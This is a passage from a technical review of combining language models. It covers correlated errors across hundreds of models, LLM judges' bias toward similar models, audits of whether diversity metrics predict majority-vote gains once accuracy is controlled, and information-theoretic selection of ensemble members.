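TOPLA needs labelled data from the target task, first to prune the pool and then to train the combiner. The experiments used about 9,800 labelled questions from MMLU, 7,472 from GSM8K, 20,000 from SearchQA and 40,000 articles from XSum. Tekin and colleagues found that TOPLA could beat the best untrained member with a small part of this data, although its performance rose considerably with more. They list the need for labels as a limitation and suggest reducing it with synthetic data.

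In every reported test, the training and test questions came from the same dataset, so the gains are in-distribution and may not hold on different questions. In the RL-Focal experiments, a similar trained combiner did poorly outside its training benchmark. The choice of members could also become outdated if the questions change, because focal diversity measures failures on one set of validation questions.

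These scores are now dated. The pool comes from the Llama 2 era, and small single models have since outscored the ensemble on GSM8K. *AdaFuse* (2026) reports 81.05% for Llama-3.1-8B, which has about a ninth of the parameters of Llama-70b, against TOPLA's 79.01%. In the RL-Focal experiments, the same model scored 84.5% and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B scored 91.6%. Replacing the pool with a newer model would have improved answers to school mathematics problems more than combining the pool's models.

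Stronger models also leave less room for a gain. With a newer pool of fourteen models, Tekin and colleagues report 83.59% on MMLU for RL-Focal and 82.68% for the best single model, Qwen-2.5-72B. The difference is 0.91 points, and the standard error of the ensemble's score is 0.73. Yet the pool's oracle accuracy was 95.73%, so at least one model correctly answered many of the questions that the ensemble got wrong.

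## Correlated errors: a study of more than 350 language models

LLM-TOPLA searched a pool of eight models for members that fail on different questions. The number of such models in a larger pool depends on how often language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. This was more common among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

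### Agreement on wrong answers

Two of the three datasets came from public leaderboards with multiple-choice questions. The Hugging Face leaderboard covers open models, many of them variants of one another. Stanford's Helm also covers proprietary models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves.

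On the leaderboards, the study measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Leaving out correct answers matters because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. A four-option question has three wrong options, so two models that pick among them at random match one time in three. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the match rate expected by chance to 12.7%.

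| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected by chance | Average agreement when both err | Pairs above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% | 97.5% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% | 100% |

The chance level assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, which is rarely true of exam questions. Suppose that, among the models that miss a question, 70% choose one wrong option, 20% choose another and 10% choose the third. Two unrelated models that both miss it will then match 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time, not far below the 60% on Helm. A high rate of agreement reduces the benefit of combining models, but it does not prove that they have anything in common beyond choosing the same tempting option.

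For the résumés, the researchers subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average quality from different companies. Zero is the wrong baseline here too, because the same human rating is subtracted from both models' ratings. If all three sets of ratings were unrelated and varied equally, the correlation between the differences would still be 0.5.

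### Which models err alike

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models mattered, holding the others fixed. On Hugging Face, agreement on errors was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, where architecture and size were often unknown, a shared company added 2.2 points, while for the résumés its effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

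On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect. The regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, 74% if both are one standard deviation above average, and 52% if both are one standard deviation below. The trend is much weaker on Hugging Face, where the corresponding figures are 40%, 45% and 39%.

The result also depends on which questions are counted. An appendix repeats the analysis on all questions that at least one model of the pair missed. On Hugging Face, a model's own accuracy then made no difference, and only the combination of the two accuracies mattered. Two models well above average shared about two points more errors, as did two models well below average, so by this count models of similar accuracy err alike. However, this count gives accurate models a lower share of joint errors even when their errors are independent. Two independent models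 with 50% accuracy both fail on a third of the questions that either misses, while two with 80% accuracy both fail on only a ninth. On Helm, accuracy raised agreement under both counts.

The features explained between 34% and 61% of the variation among pairs, so other factors account for much of the overlap. Even models from different companies can make nearly the same errors. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which made up about 22% of the benchmark. The researchers knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two models.

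### Adjusting similarity for accuracy

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* addresses the same problem with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). CAPA builds on error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often independent models of the same accuracy would be. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. It also ignores confidence, so it treats two models that split their probability 49–51 and 51–49 between two options as disagreeing completely.

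CAPA first computes the probability that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$. In the 49–51 example, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.49 × 0.51 + 0.51 × 0.49, or about 50%.

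The next step is the agreement to expect from independent models. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If every question has $k$ options, and independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong ones,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}, \qquad \text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

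Suppose two models each assign the correct option a probability of 80% on average, on questions with four options. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 65.3%. If the observed agreement is 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.28, so the models show 28% of the possible agreement beyond the expected level. A CAPA of zero means the models agree as much as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less.

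Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used, BBH and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. The trend also appeared when the researchers used only each model's top answer, which suggests that capable models don't look more alike merely because they are more confident. Confidence could affect the scores because CAPA gives even identical models a low score when they are unsure. Kim and colleagues used the same leaderboard as one of their two, so the studies are not fully independent.

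### Judges, students and job applicants

Developers often use one language model to grade another, which is risky if the two share errors. Kim and colleagues treated a judge model's answers as the answer key and found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model on 60%, all of which the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 20%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, the judge marks another 12% of the total as correct, and the weaker model appears to score 72%. A model more accurate than the judge loses credit instead, because the judge marks its correct answers wrong on any question the judge got wrong.

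Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges graded free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and its grade was between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the model's accuracy. Using a judge from another company therefore does not rule out favouritism.

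Similarity also limits how much one model can learn from another. In weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, students improved more when their errors differed from their supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap. The second figure is more informative because when a supervisor is far more accurate than its student, the student has more to learn from it and the two are also less similar.

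Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by firms that rank the same applicants and each interview the top quarter. If all firms use the same model for the same job, three quarters of applicants get no interviews. If 20 firms rank applicants at random, that share falls to 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share was about 20%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the gap between 20% and 0.3% shows that different models' decisions are far from independent.

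The results changed when each firm could hire only one person and applicants could choose among offers. When all firms shared a single model, the same people received several offers, so the applicants who found jobs got firms they liked better. Firms hired the best applicants when each used a recent model from a different company. These models were more accurate than randomly chosen ones but also more correlated, so in this case accuracy mattered more than diversity.

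### Predicting shared failure from ordinary text

The measures so far need questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether ordinary text could be used to predict which models will fail together. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file compressor to compare the responses.

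A compressor shortens text by exploiting patterns. If two responses share patterns, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. With C(x) as the compressed length of text x, the normalised compression distance is

$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}.$$

If two responses compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,400 bytes together, their distance is 0.4. If they had no patterns in common, the pair would take 2,000 bytes and the distance would be 1.

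This distance partly reflects which characters the responses contain and how often. To remove that part, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response 20 times, which preserves the mix of characters but destroys their order. They used the distances between the shuffled texts to predict the original distances, then subtracted the predictions from the originals. A positive remainder means two models order their text more differently than their mix of characters would suggest.

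They then ran the models five times on each of ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer in cases where at least one was wrong. They corrected this for chance, using the other 36 models to estimate how likely a model was to choose each wrong answer.

Pairs of models with a larger remainder shared fewer failures. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation averaged −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. The chance-corrected measure of shared failure fell from 0.167 in the least distant group of pairs to 0.086 in the most distant. This measure barely changed with differences in meaning (0.141 and 0.139), so two models can phrase the same ideas in similar words and still fail on different questions.

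The shuffling step is essential. Without it, more distant pairs shared slightly *more* failures (a correlation of +0.101), so choosing models that are far apart by plain compression distance would tend to select pairs that fail together. The result also depends on how one adjusts for accuracy. With accuracy as the only control, the correlation was −0.143 using ranks but −0.026 using a straight-line fit to the raw values. Even −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation that remains after the controls. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models improves an ensemble.

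### Recent frontier models

The leaderboard studies used models from 2024 and earlier. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges picking the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models that averaged 66% accuracy. The three frontier models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing models from different companies did not make errors less correlated, since frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42 and three of Google's Gemini models had a correlation of 0.40. The correlation between frontier and small open models was only 0.07.

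These figures fit the earlier finding that accurate models make similar mistakes, but a few wrong labels could produce much of the effect. If 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently makes a mistake on 4% of the pairs, every judge appears to be about 92% accurate, and the correlation between their apparent errors is 0.46. For judges that are truly wrong 30% of the time, the same bad labels produce a correlation of only 0.03. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels barely changed the result, but they ran that test on the small open models, where wrong labels matter least.

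On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the frontier models were only 71% accurate and their error correlation was 0.60. A few bad labels could not account for so many shared errors. The models may have had common blind spots or consistently disagreed with the human annotators about which response was better.

Models also share errors on specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model.

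### Why models make the same mistakes

Correlated errors have several plausible causes. Companies train models on much of the same public text, which may contain misconceptions. Some models learn from the outputs of others, a practice called distillation, and can inherit their mistakes. Questions can also cause correlated errors if they are ambiguous, contain a very tempting wrong option or have the wrong answer in the key.

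In the regressions, models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, which suggests that common origins matter. This does not separate the effect of training data from that of design, because models from one company often share both. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, which rules out distillation within a company but not distillation from a competitor's model. Neither study controlled what the models were trained on.

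Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, than among base models. They suggest that developers may use similar data for this training. By contrast, Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning three small judges with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, slightly lowered their average error correlation, from 0.174 to 0.153.

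To test architecture, Goel and colleagues compared two Falcon3 models, one a transformer (the standard design for language models) and the other based on an alternative design called Mamba. The instruction-tuned Falcon transformer had a CAPA of 0.173 with Llama 3.1, while the Mamba version had 0.067, and in all four such comparisons the Mamba version's similarity was less than half the transformer's. They concluded that a new architecture may not be enough to make models diverse, though these results suggest it may help more than that conclusion implies. But they tested only one Mamba family, so differences in training could also explain the gap.

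Bad questions are harder to rule out because they can create the trend that both leaderboard studies found. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions, ten of which have a wrong answer in the key. All models give the same correct answer to those ten and are marked wrong, while their errors on the other 90 are independent and random. Two models that each get half of the 90 right will agree on 54% of the questions where both are marked wrong. This rises to 94% for two models that each get 90% of them right, because nearly all the questions they both miss are faulty. CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy, also rises, from 0.14 to 0.49, because the adjustment assumes that independent models' errors fall on random questions.

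Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, where most faulty ones should be. This counts against faulty questions as the main cause. But they averaged over models of all abilities, so the check does not show whether similarity would still rise with accuracy among questions of equal difficulty. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the frontier models' correlation on RewardBench stayed almost unchanged. However, they judged difficulty by the failures of the small open models, which are a poor guide to what frontier models find hard.

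*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked the answer key more directly, in a study of 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible label errors, and removing them changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%. The models' errors still had a correlation of about 0.65 in analyses that limited the influence of extreme items. The models also had to produce numbers rather than choose from a list, so tempting wrong options cannot explain the correlation. This is good evidence that models can share real mistakes, but it does not show where the mistakes come from, and the result may not hold for frontier models.

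The format of a test can also make errors overlap. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) rotated the answer options and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest common pattern among 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters. Most of it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so letter preference is unlikely to explain why the most accurate models make similar errors.

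## Do diversity metrics predict gains? A test on 31,900 ensembles

If accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, an ensemble may look diverse mainly because its members are weak, and choosing members by a diversity score risks choosing weak models. Donghwan Kim (not the Kim who led the study of more than 350 models) examined this risk in a July 2026 preprint. Kim formed every possible small ensemble from 30 models and checked whether five diversity measures, including focal diversity, predict when a majority vote beats the ensemble's best member.

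### Thirty models and 356 questions

Kim ran the models through OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models. Each model received the same 500 randomly chosen questions, with instructions to reason step by step and end with the letter of one option. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy ranged from 49.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 85.4% for Qwen3.6-plus, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 near the top.

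A script then searched the output for that letter. At first, only 18 of the 500 questions had a readable answer from all 30 models. Kim reran the unreadable cases with a higher output limit and, if that failed, with simpler prompts that asked for only the letter. This raised the number to 356, and the main results use only these questions.

The 356 questions Kim kept are easier than the 144 that dropped out. The models averaged 79.1% on the kept questions and 65.9% on the others, and they also disagreed less on the kept questions (17.8% against 31.6%).

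Thirty models form 435 pairs, 4,060 trios and 27,405 groups of four, or 31,900 ensembles in total. Kim repeated the analysis with 29 models and 338 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

For each ensemble, Kim recorded the vote's gain in accuracy over the best member. The vote's accuracy alone would be a poor target because three strong models score well together whether or not voting helps. Gain over the average member overstates the benefit of voting when members differ widely in accuracy.

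### How often a vote beats its best member

The vote beat the best member in 1.27% of the 31,900 ensembles. This figure makes voting look worse than it is, because the scoring rule gave most ensembles little or no chance of beating their best member. Kim counted a question as correct only if more than half of the members answered it correctly. In a pair, both members must be correct, so the vote can never be more accurate than the weaker member. A group of four needs three correct members, so a two-two split counts as wrong, and none of the 27,405 groups of four beat its best member.

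All the wins, about 405, therefore came from trios. These wins make up 1.27% of all ensembles but 9.98% of the 4,060 trios, and the second figure is more informative. Under other rules, groups of four also won, in 4.52% of cases when the most common answer counted as the vote and in 8.50% when Kim left out the tied questions.

These comparisons pick the best member in hindsight, but a user has to choose in advance. To imitate this, Kim split the 356 questions at random into two halves, picked each trio's best member on one half and compared it with the vote on the other. Over 20 splits, the vote beat the preselected member in only 18.71% of trios on average. Part of the increase over the hindsight comparisons may be noise, because with 178 questions a vote that is slightly worse than the best member can more easily come out ahead by luck.

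Oracle accuracy exceeded the best member's accuracy in every ensemble on both benchmarks. This requires only one question that the best member missed and another member got right, but it means that no vote failed because the other members had no correct answers to add. The vote usually lost more of the best member's correct answers than it gained from the others.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found the same pattern with 15 models from nine providers. Across all 455 trios, voting scored an average of 10 percentage points below the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below on a mix of easier benchmarks. Trios with less correlated errors tended to get better results on MMLU-Pro, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

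### Why weak models look diverse

Even when models make independent errors, a more diverse ensemble can benefit less from voting. Three models with 90% accuracy disagree on 18% of questions per pair, and their majority vote is 7.2 points more accurate than any one of them. Three models with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70% disagree about twice as often, on an average of 36.7% of questions per pair, but their majority vote is 3.2 points less accurate than the best model alone.

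The identity that links a pair's average error rate to its double fault and disagreement shows why. Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Both are right on 70, only the first is right on 10, only the second is right on another 10, and both are wrong on 10. Each model has 80% accuracy, so the mean error rate is 20%. The double fault is 10% and the disagreement is 20%, which gives

$$1 - \text{mean accuracy} = \text{double fault} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{disagreement}, \qquad 20\% = 10\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 20\%.$$

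The identity also holds for larger ensembles when each quantity is an average over all pairs.

Kim adds a measure called strict diversity, the share of questions that at least one of the two models gets wrong. It equals disagreement plus double fault, or 30% in the example. The table compares this pair, in the first row, with three others.

| Both right | Only first right | Only second right | Both wrong | Mean accuracy | Disagreement | Double fault | Strict diversity |
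|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 75 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 80% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| 65 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 70% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

In the three rows with 80% accuracy, each extra 10 points of disagreement lowers the double fault by exactly 5 points and raises strict diversity by 5. At a fixed mean accuracy, the three measures carry the same information, so it makes no sense to ask which matters most. The last row has the highest strict diversity in the table and the weakest models.

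Across trios of real models, strict diversity and mean error rate had a rank correlation of 0.991 on MMLU-Pro and 0.988 on TruthfulQA, so ranking trios from most to least diverse is almost the same as ranking them from weakest to strongest. This is not mathematically guaranteed, because strict diversity also depends on how much the models' errors overlap, but the overlap varied too little in this pool to change the order much.

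The other measures depend on accuracy to different degrees. On MMLU-Pro, the best member's accuracy and the mean accuracy together accounted for 92% of the variation in disagreement, 86% in double fault and 56% in Jaccard overlap, which is the number of questions both models miss divided by the number that at least one misses. They accounted for the least variation in focal diversity, 45% on MMLU-Pro and 23% on TruthfulQA.

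### What remains after adjusting for accuracy

A partial rank correlation can show whether a diversity measure helps predict gain once accuracy is known. The calculation ranks all the trios by focal diversity, by gain, by the accuracy of the best member and by mean accuracy. It then uses the two accuracy rankings to predict each trio's rank for focal diversity, and records how far the actual rank is above or below the prediction. It does the same for gain. The partial correlation is the correlation between these two sets of differences. It is positive if trios that are more diverse than their accuracies predict also tend to gain more than their accuracies predict. A value near zero means that focal diversity adds almost nothing once the members' accuracy is known.

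Kim calculated these correlations with gain for the 4,060 trios on MMLU-Pro.

| Measure | No adjustment | Adjusted for best accuracy | Adjusted for best and mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity | −0.650 | −0.799 | +0.339 |
| Disagreement | −0.667 | −0.742 | +0.292 |
| Jaccard overlap | +0.537 | +0.530 | −0.226 |
| Focal diversity | −0.537 | −0.532 | +0.049 |
| Double fault | −0.449 | −0.815 | −0.432 |

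Most gains in this pool were negative, so a trio with a "larger gain" usually just lost less. This helps explain why diversity seems to hurt and shared errors seem to help in the first column, where trios with more disagreement or higher focal diversity gained less and trios with more overlapping errors gained more. Three similar strong models agree on most questions and lose little by voting, while a strong model and two weak ones disagree much more often and lose a lot.

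Adjusting for the best member's accuracy alone barely changes the correlation between focal diversity and gain. Adjusting for mean accuracy as well removes it, which probably means that among trios with equally strong best members, those with higher focal diversity had weaker partners. For groups of four, the fully adjusted correlation was −0.138, so higher focal diversity went with slightly smaller gains.

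More than half of the variation in focal diversity was unrelated to the two accuracy figures, so the metric does not just measure accuracy. But that part of the variation hardly predicted which trios gained from a vote.

The positive adjusted figures for strict diversity and disagreement are fragile. Only 1.1% of the variation in strict diversity remains after the adjustment, so a small error in the adjustment can change the result. The figure of +0.339 depends on the assumption that accuracy has a linear relationship with the other rankings. When Kim dropped that assumption and compared trios within bands of similar accuracy, the figure fell to +0.092.

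Double fault is the only one of the five measures whose correlation kept its sign throughout. For trios, much of this follows from how votes work. When exactly two members miss a question, one of the three pairs fails together, and when all three miss it, all three pairs do. It follows that

$$\text{vote's error rate} = 3 \times \text{average double fault} - 2 \times \text{share of questions all three miss}.$$

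For three independent models with 70% accuracy, the average double fault is 9% and all three fail on 2.7% of questions. The vote's error rate is 3 × 9% − 2 × 2.7% = 21.6%, which matches the 78.4% accuracy calculated directly. Since double fault is part of the formula for the gain, we should expect a negative correlation between the two. Kim also calls the direction unsurprising.

The formula also shows that double fault leaves out how often all three members fail. Chen proves that for three or more models, no statistic calculated from pairs can determine how often they all fail.

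### How far the result holds

The negative correlation for double fault held across many variations of the analysis. It was −0.510 when Kim compared only trios with the same best accuracy and nearly the same mean accuracy, and −0.553 on TruthfulQA. It stayed between −0.454 and −0.388 when Kim left out any one of the 30 models.

However, the size of the correlation depended heavily on the questions and the models. In a smaller pool, all 16 models gave readable answers to the same 451 questions, which removed most of the bias towards easy questions. The correlation then fell to −0.236. Among nine models from Chinese developers it was −0.038, although these models form only 84 trios.

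The link was also weak on hard questions, where a user would most want several models to correct one another. Kim used 15 of the models to sort questions by difficulty and tested trios of the other 15, so no model helped define the difficulty of the questions it was tested on. In two splits of this kind, the correlation was −0.85 and −0.75 on easy questions but only −0.22 and −0.18 on hard ones. About 63% of the questions that dropped out of the main analysis were hard, so the headline figure of −0.432 comes from questions that favour the measure.

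Double fault is also a weak guide to which trios are worth using. Kim measured it on half of the questions and tried to predict which trios would beat their best member on the other half. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.597, meaning that in a random pair of trios, one that beat its best member and one that did not, the successful trio had the lower double fault about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test did not adjust double fault for accuracy, so combining the two might work better. But the same labelled answers can be used to test a trio's vote directly, and Kim's estimates suggest that a trio's gain is fairly stable from one set of questions to another.

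The ensembles share models, so they provide far less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. Each model belongs to 406 of the 4,060 trios, so one unusual model affects a tenth of the data. Kim therefore reports no significance tests for the trios, and instead repeatedly drew random sets of models from the pool and recalculated the correlation for double fault. For trios on MMLU-Pro, 95% of the results lay between −0.539 and −0.193. For groups of four, the range was −0.523 to +0.054, which includes zero. Kim gives no such range for focal diversity, and its value of +0.049 does not rule out a modest effect in either direction.

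The preprint has a single author, who describes the analysis as exploratory and refined along the way. The repeated prompts may also have affected the results, because a model that normally reasons at length may do worse when it has to reply with one letter, and such replies are mixed in with ordinary ones.

Both benchmarks are multiple-choice, which changes how often models fail together. Chen asked models 79 graduate-level science questions from the benchmark GPQA Diamond, once with the answer options and once without. Without the options, there were 10 questions that every model missed, according to a panel of five language models that graded the answers; with the options, there were none. Options give any model some chance of guessing correctly, so Kim's finding that oracle accuracy always exceeds the best member's may partly reflect lucky guesses. Voting gains little from these, because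 one member's lucky guess rarely wins a majority.

The audit does not rule out a benefit from diversity. When Chen combined models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the single best one by an average of 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro. This is a cleaner test of diversity than most because weak models can't be mistaken for diverse ones when accuracies are similar. On competition mathematics, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

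### Pairs can win when votes have weights

The result that pairs never beat their best member comes from the voting rule. In *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, Ali (2026) gave pairs a better chance by having each of ten open models answer every question 24 times. The stronger model's answers then counted for 60% of the vote and the weaker model's for 40%, so the weaker model can change the outcome only when the stronger model's answers are split.

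With these weights, 20 of the 45 pairs gained on SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions, and the best pair gained 2.7 points over its stronger member. Only 11 pairs gained on GPQA Diamond. On a set of digital forensics tasks, where models used software tools to investigate disk images and network traffic, 7 pairs gained and the average pair lost 3.5 points.

Diversity and accuracy are also confounded in Ali's results. The plain correlation between two models' correct answers explained at most 9% of the variation in gain on any of the three datasets. One reason is that models of unequal accuracy cannot be perfectly correlated. If one model scores 90% and the other 60%, the correlation cannot exceed 0.41, because on at least 30% of all questions the stronger model must be right and the weaker one wrong. For this pair, even a modest correlation of 0.41 means that the stronger model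 correctly answers every question the weaker one does.

Ali therefore divided each correlation by the highest value the two models' accuracies allow. The adjusted correlation explained 67% of the variation in gain on SuperGPQA, but only 18% on GPQA Diamond and 8% on the forensic tasks. The difference between the two models' accuracies alone explained 56%, 18% and 68%, respectively.

A formula that combines the adjusted correlation with the accuracies was more dependable. Ali set its two constants on SuperGPQA, where it explained 71% of the variation. With the same constants, it explained 28% on GPQA Diamond and 73% on the forensic tasks. Diversity can therefore help predict gains when combined with the two models' accuracies.

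Where it was possible, testing the vote directly still predicted gains better than the formula did. With two answers per model on SuperGPQA, ranking the pairs by a trial vote gave a correlation of 0.90 with their final gains, compared with 0.73 for the formula. The formula is most useful when each model has answered only once, because the 60:40 vote then always follows the stronger model and can't show how a larger vote would perform.

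### What the audit means for LLM-TOPLA

LLM-TOPLA selects models partly by focal diversity, so an adjusted correlation of +0.049 counts against its metric. But Kim's audit covered plain majority votes and explicitly excluded trained combiners, so it did not test LLM-TOPLA itself. Tekin and colleagues trained a combiner, which can learn when to rely on each member and so might benefit from differences that are useless or harmful in a vote. This defence is reasonable, but it remains a hypothesis until someone tests focal diversity with trained combiners and adjusts for accuracy.

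For multiple-choice and mathematics questions, LLM-TOPLA's pruning score also counts a subset's accuracy on validation questions. *Robust Few-Shot Ensemble Learning with Focal Diversity-Based Pruning* (2024), an earlier study of models that learn from a few examples, combines accuracy and focal diversity in the same way. RL-Focal, a later system by Tekin and colleagues, rewards both the diversity of errors and the performance of the selected models. A weak but diverse subset is therefore less likely to score highly than it would be with focal diversity alone. But the accuracy term may also be the reason these methods choose good subsets.

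The audit does more to undermine the evidence for the metric. Tekin and colleagues justified focal diversity with a plot that did not adjust for the members' accuracy. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* has a similar plot, in which the scores of subsets drawn from six models correlate with the subsets' accuracy on questions about images. Kim's results show that such a correlation can vanish or change sign after adjusting for accuracy. The target matters too, because both plots show each subset's performance, which can be high simply because the subset contains a good model.

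Tekin and colleagues also reported that most of the smaller subsets outperformed the best single model in the pool. In Kim's study, only a tenth of trios beat even their own best member. LLM-TOPLA's trained combiner and its older, weaker pool are likely reasons for the difference. If so, LLM-TOPLA's measured gains can be real even though focal diversity contributed little to them.

Researchers could settle the question with little compute by training LLM-TOPLA's smaller combiner on every subset of the pool and comparing each combiner's gain with the subset's focal diversity, after adjusting for the accuracy of the subset's members. The result would show whether focal diversity predicts the gain from combining models or only reflects how good the individual models are.

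## Choosing members by the information they add

Kim's audit suggests that a diversity score is of little use on its own, because it can make weak models look complementary. An alternative is to account for accuracy and overlap together by measuring how much a model's answers reveal about the correct answer beyond what the other members' answers already reveal. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) apply this idea in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* to a user who has a large pool of models but has the budget to run only a few on each question. They consider only yes-or-no questions, which keeps the mathematics simple.

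### Measuring information in bits

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the correct answer is equally likely to be yes or no, the uncertainty is one bit. If evidence makes one answer correct with probability p, the remaining uncertainty is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A model that is right 80% of the time leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so its answers carry 0.28 bits of information. A coin flip carries none and a perfect model carries one bit. For a set S of models, with Y as the correct answer and $X_S$ as the models' answers,

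$$I(Y; X_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S),$$

where H(Y) is the uncertainty before anyone sees the models' answers and $H(Y \mid X_S)$ is the average uncertainty afterwards.

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models err independently, the best ensemble of a given size consists of the most accurate models. The proof relies on being able to imitate a worse model by randomly flipping some of a better model's answers. Flipping a third of an 80% model's answers, for example, produces a 60% model. The better model therefore always carries at least as much information, and the only reason to leave it out is that its errors are correlated with those of other members.

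### The greedy search

Finding the best subset is hard in a large pool, so Turkmen and colleagues add one model at a time:

1. Collect every model's answers to questions with known correct answers.
2. Choose the model whose answers carry the most information alone.
3. For each remaining model, calculate how much information it would add to the models already chosen, and add the one with the highest figure.
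4. Repeat the third step until the ensemble reaches the size the user can afford.

Choosing five models from twelve this way takes 50 calculations, compared with 792 for checking every group of five. The search never reconsiders an earlier choice, so it can miss the best group.

Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and each model's errors are split evenly between questions whose answer is yes and those whose answer is no. The second member could be B, which is as accurate as A but makes mostly the same mistakes, or C, which is less accurate but errs independently of A.

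| Second member | Its accuracy | Both right | Only A right | Only second right | Both wrong | Information added to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80% | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.03 bits |
| C | 75% | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.12 bits |

The greedy search picks C. When A and B agree, they are right 83% of the time, barely more often than A alone. When A and C agree, they are right 92% of the time.

However, neither pair is more accurate than A alone. When A and C disagree, A is more likely to be right, so the best rule is to follow A on every question. Choosing C over B helps only when a third member is added. If D is also 75% accurate and errs independently of the others, a majority vote of A, C and D scores 86.3%, while A, B and D score 82%.

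Turkmen and colleagues break the added information into three parts. If a model's errors don't depend on whether the correct answer is yes or no, the information that model j adds is

$$I(Y;X_j) - I(X_j;X_S) + I(E_j;E_S),$$

where E records which questions a model gets wrong. The first term rewards accuracy, the second penalises agreement with the existing members, and the third rewards shared errors. For B the sum is 0.28 − 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.03 bits, and for C it is 0.19 − 0.07 + 0 = 0.12 bits.

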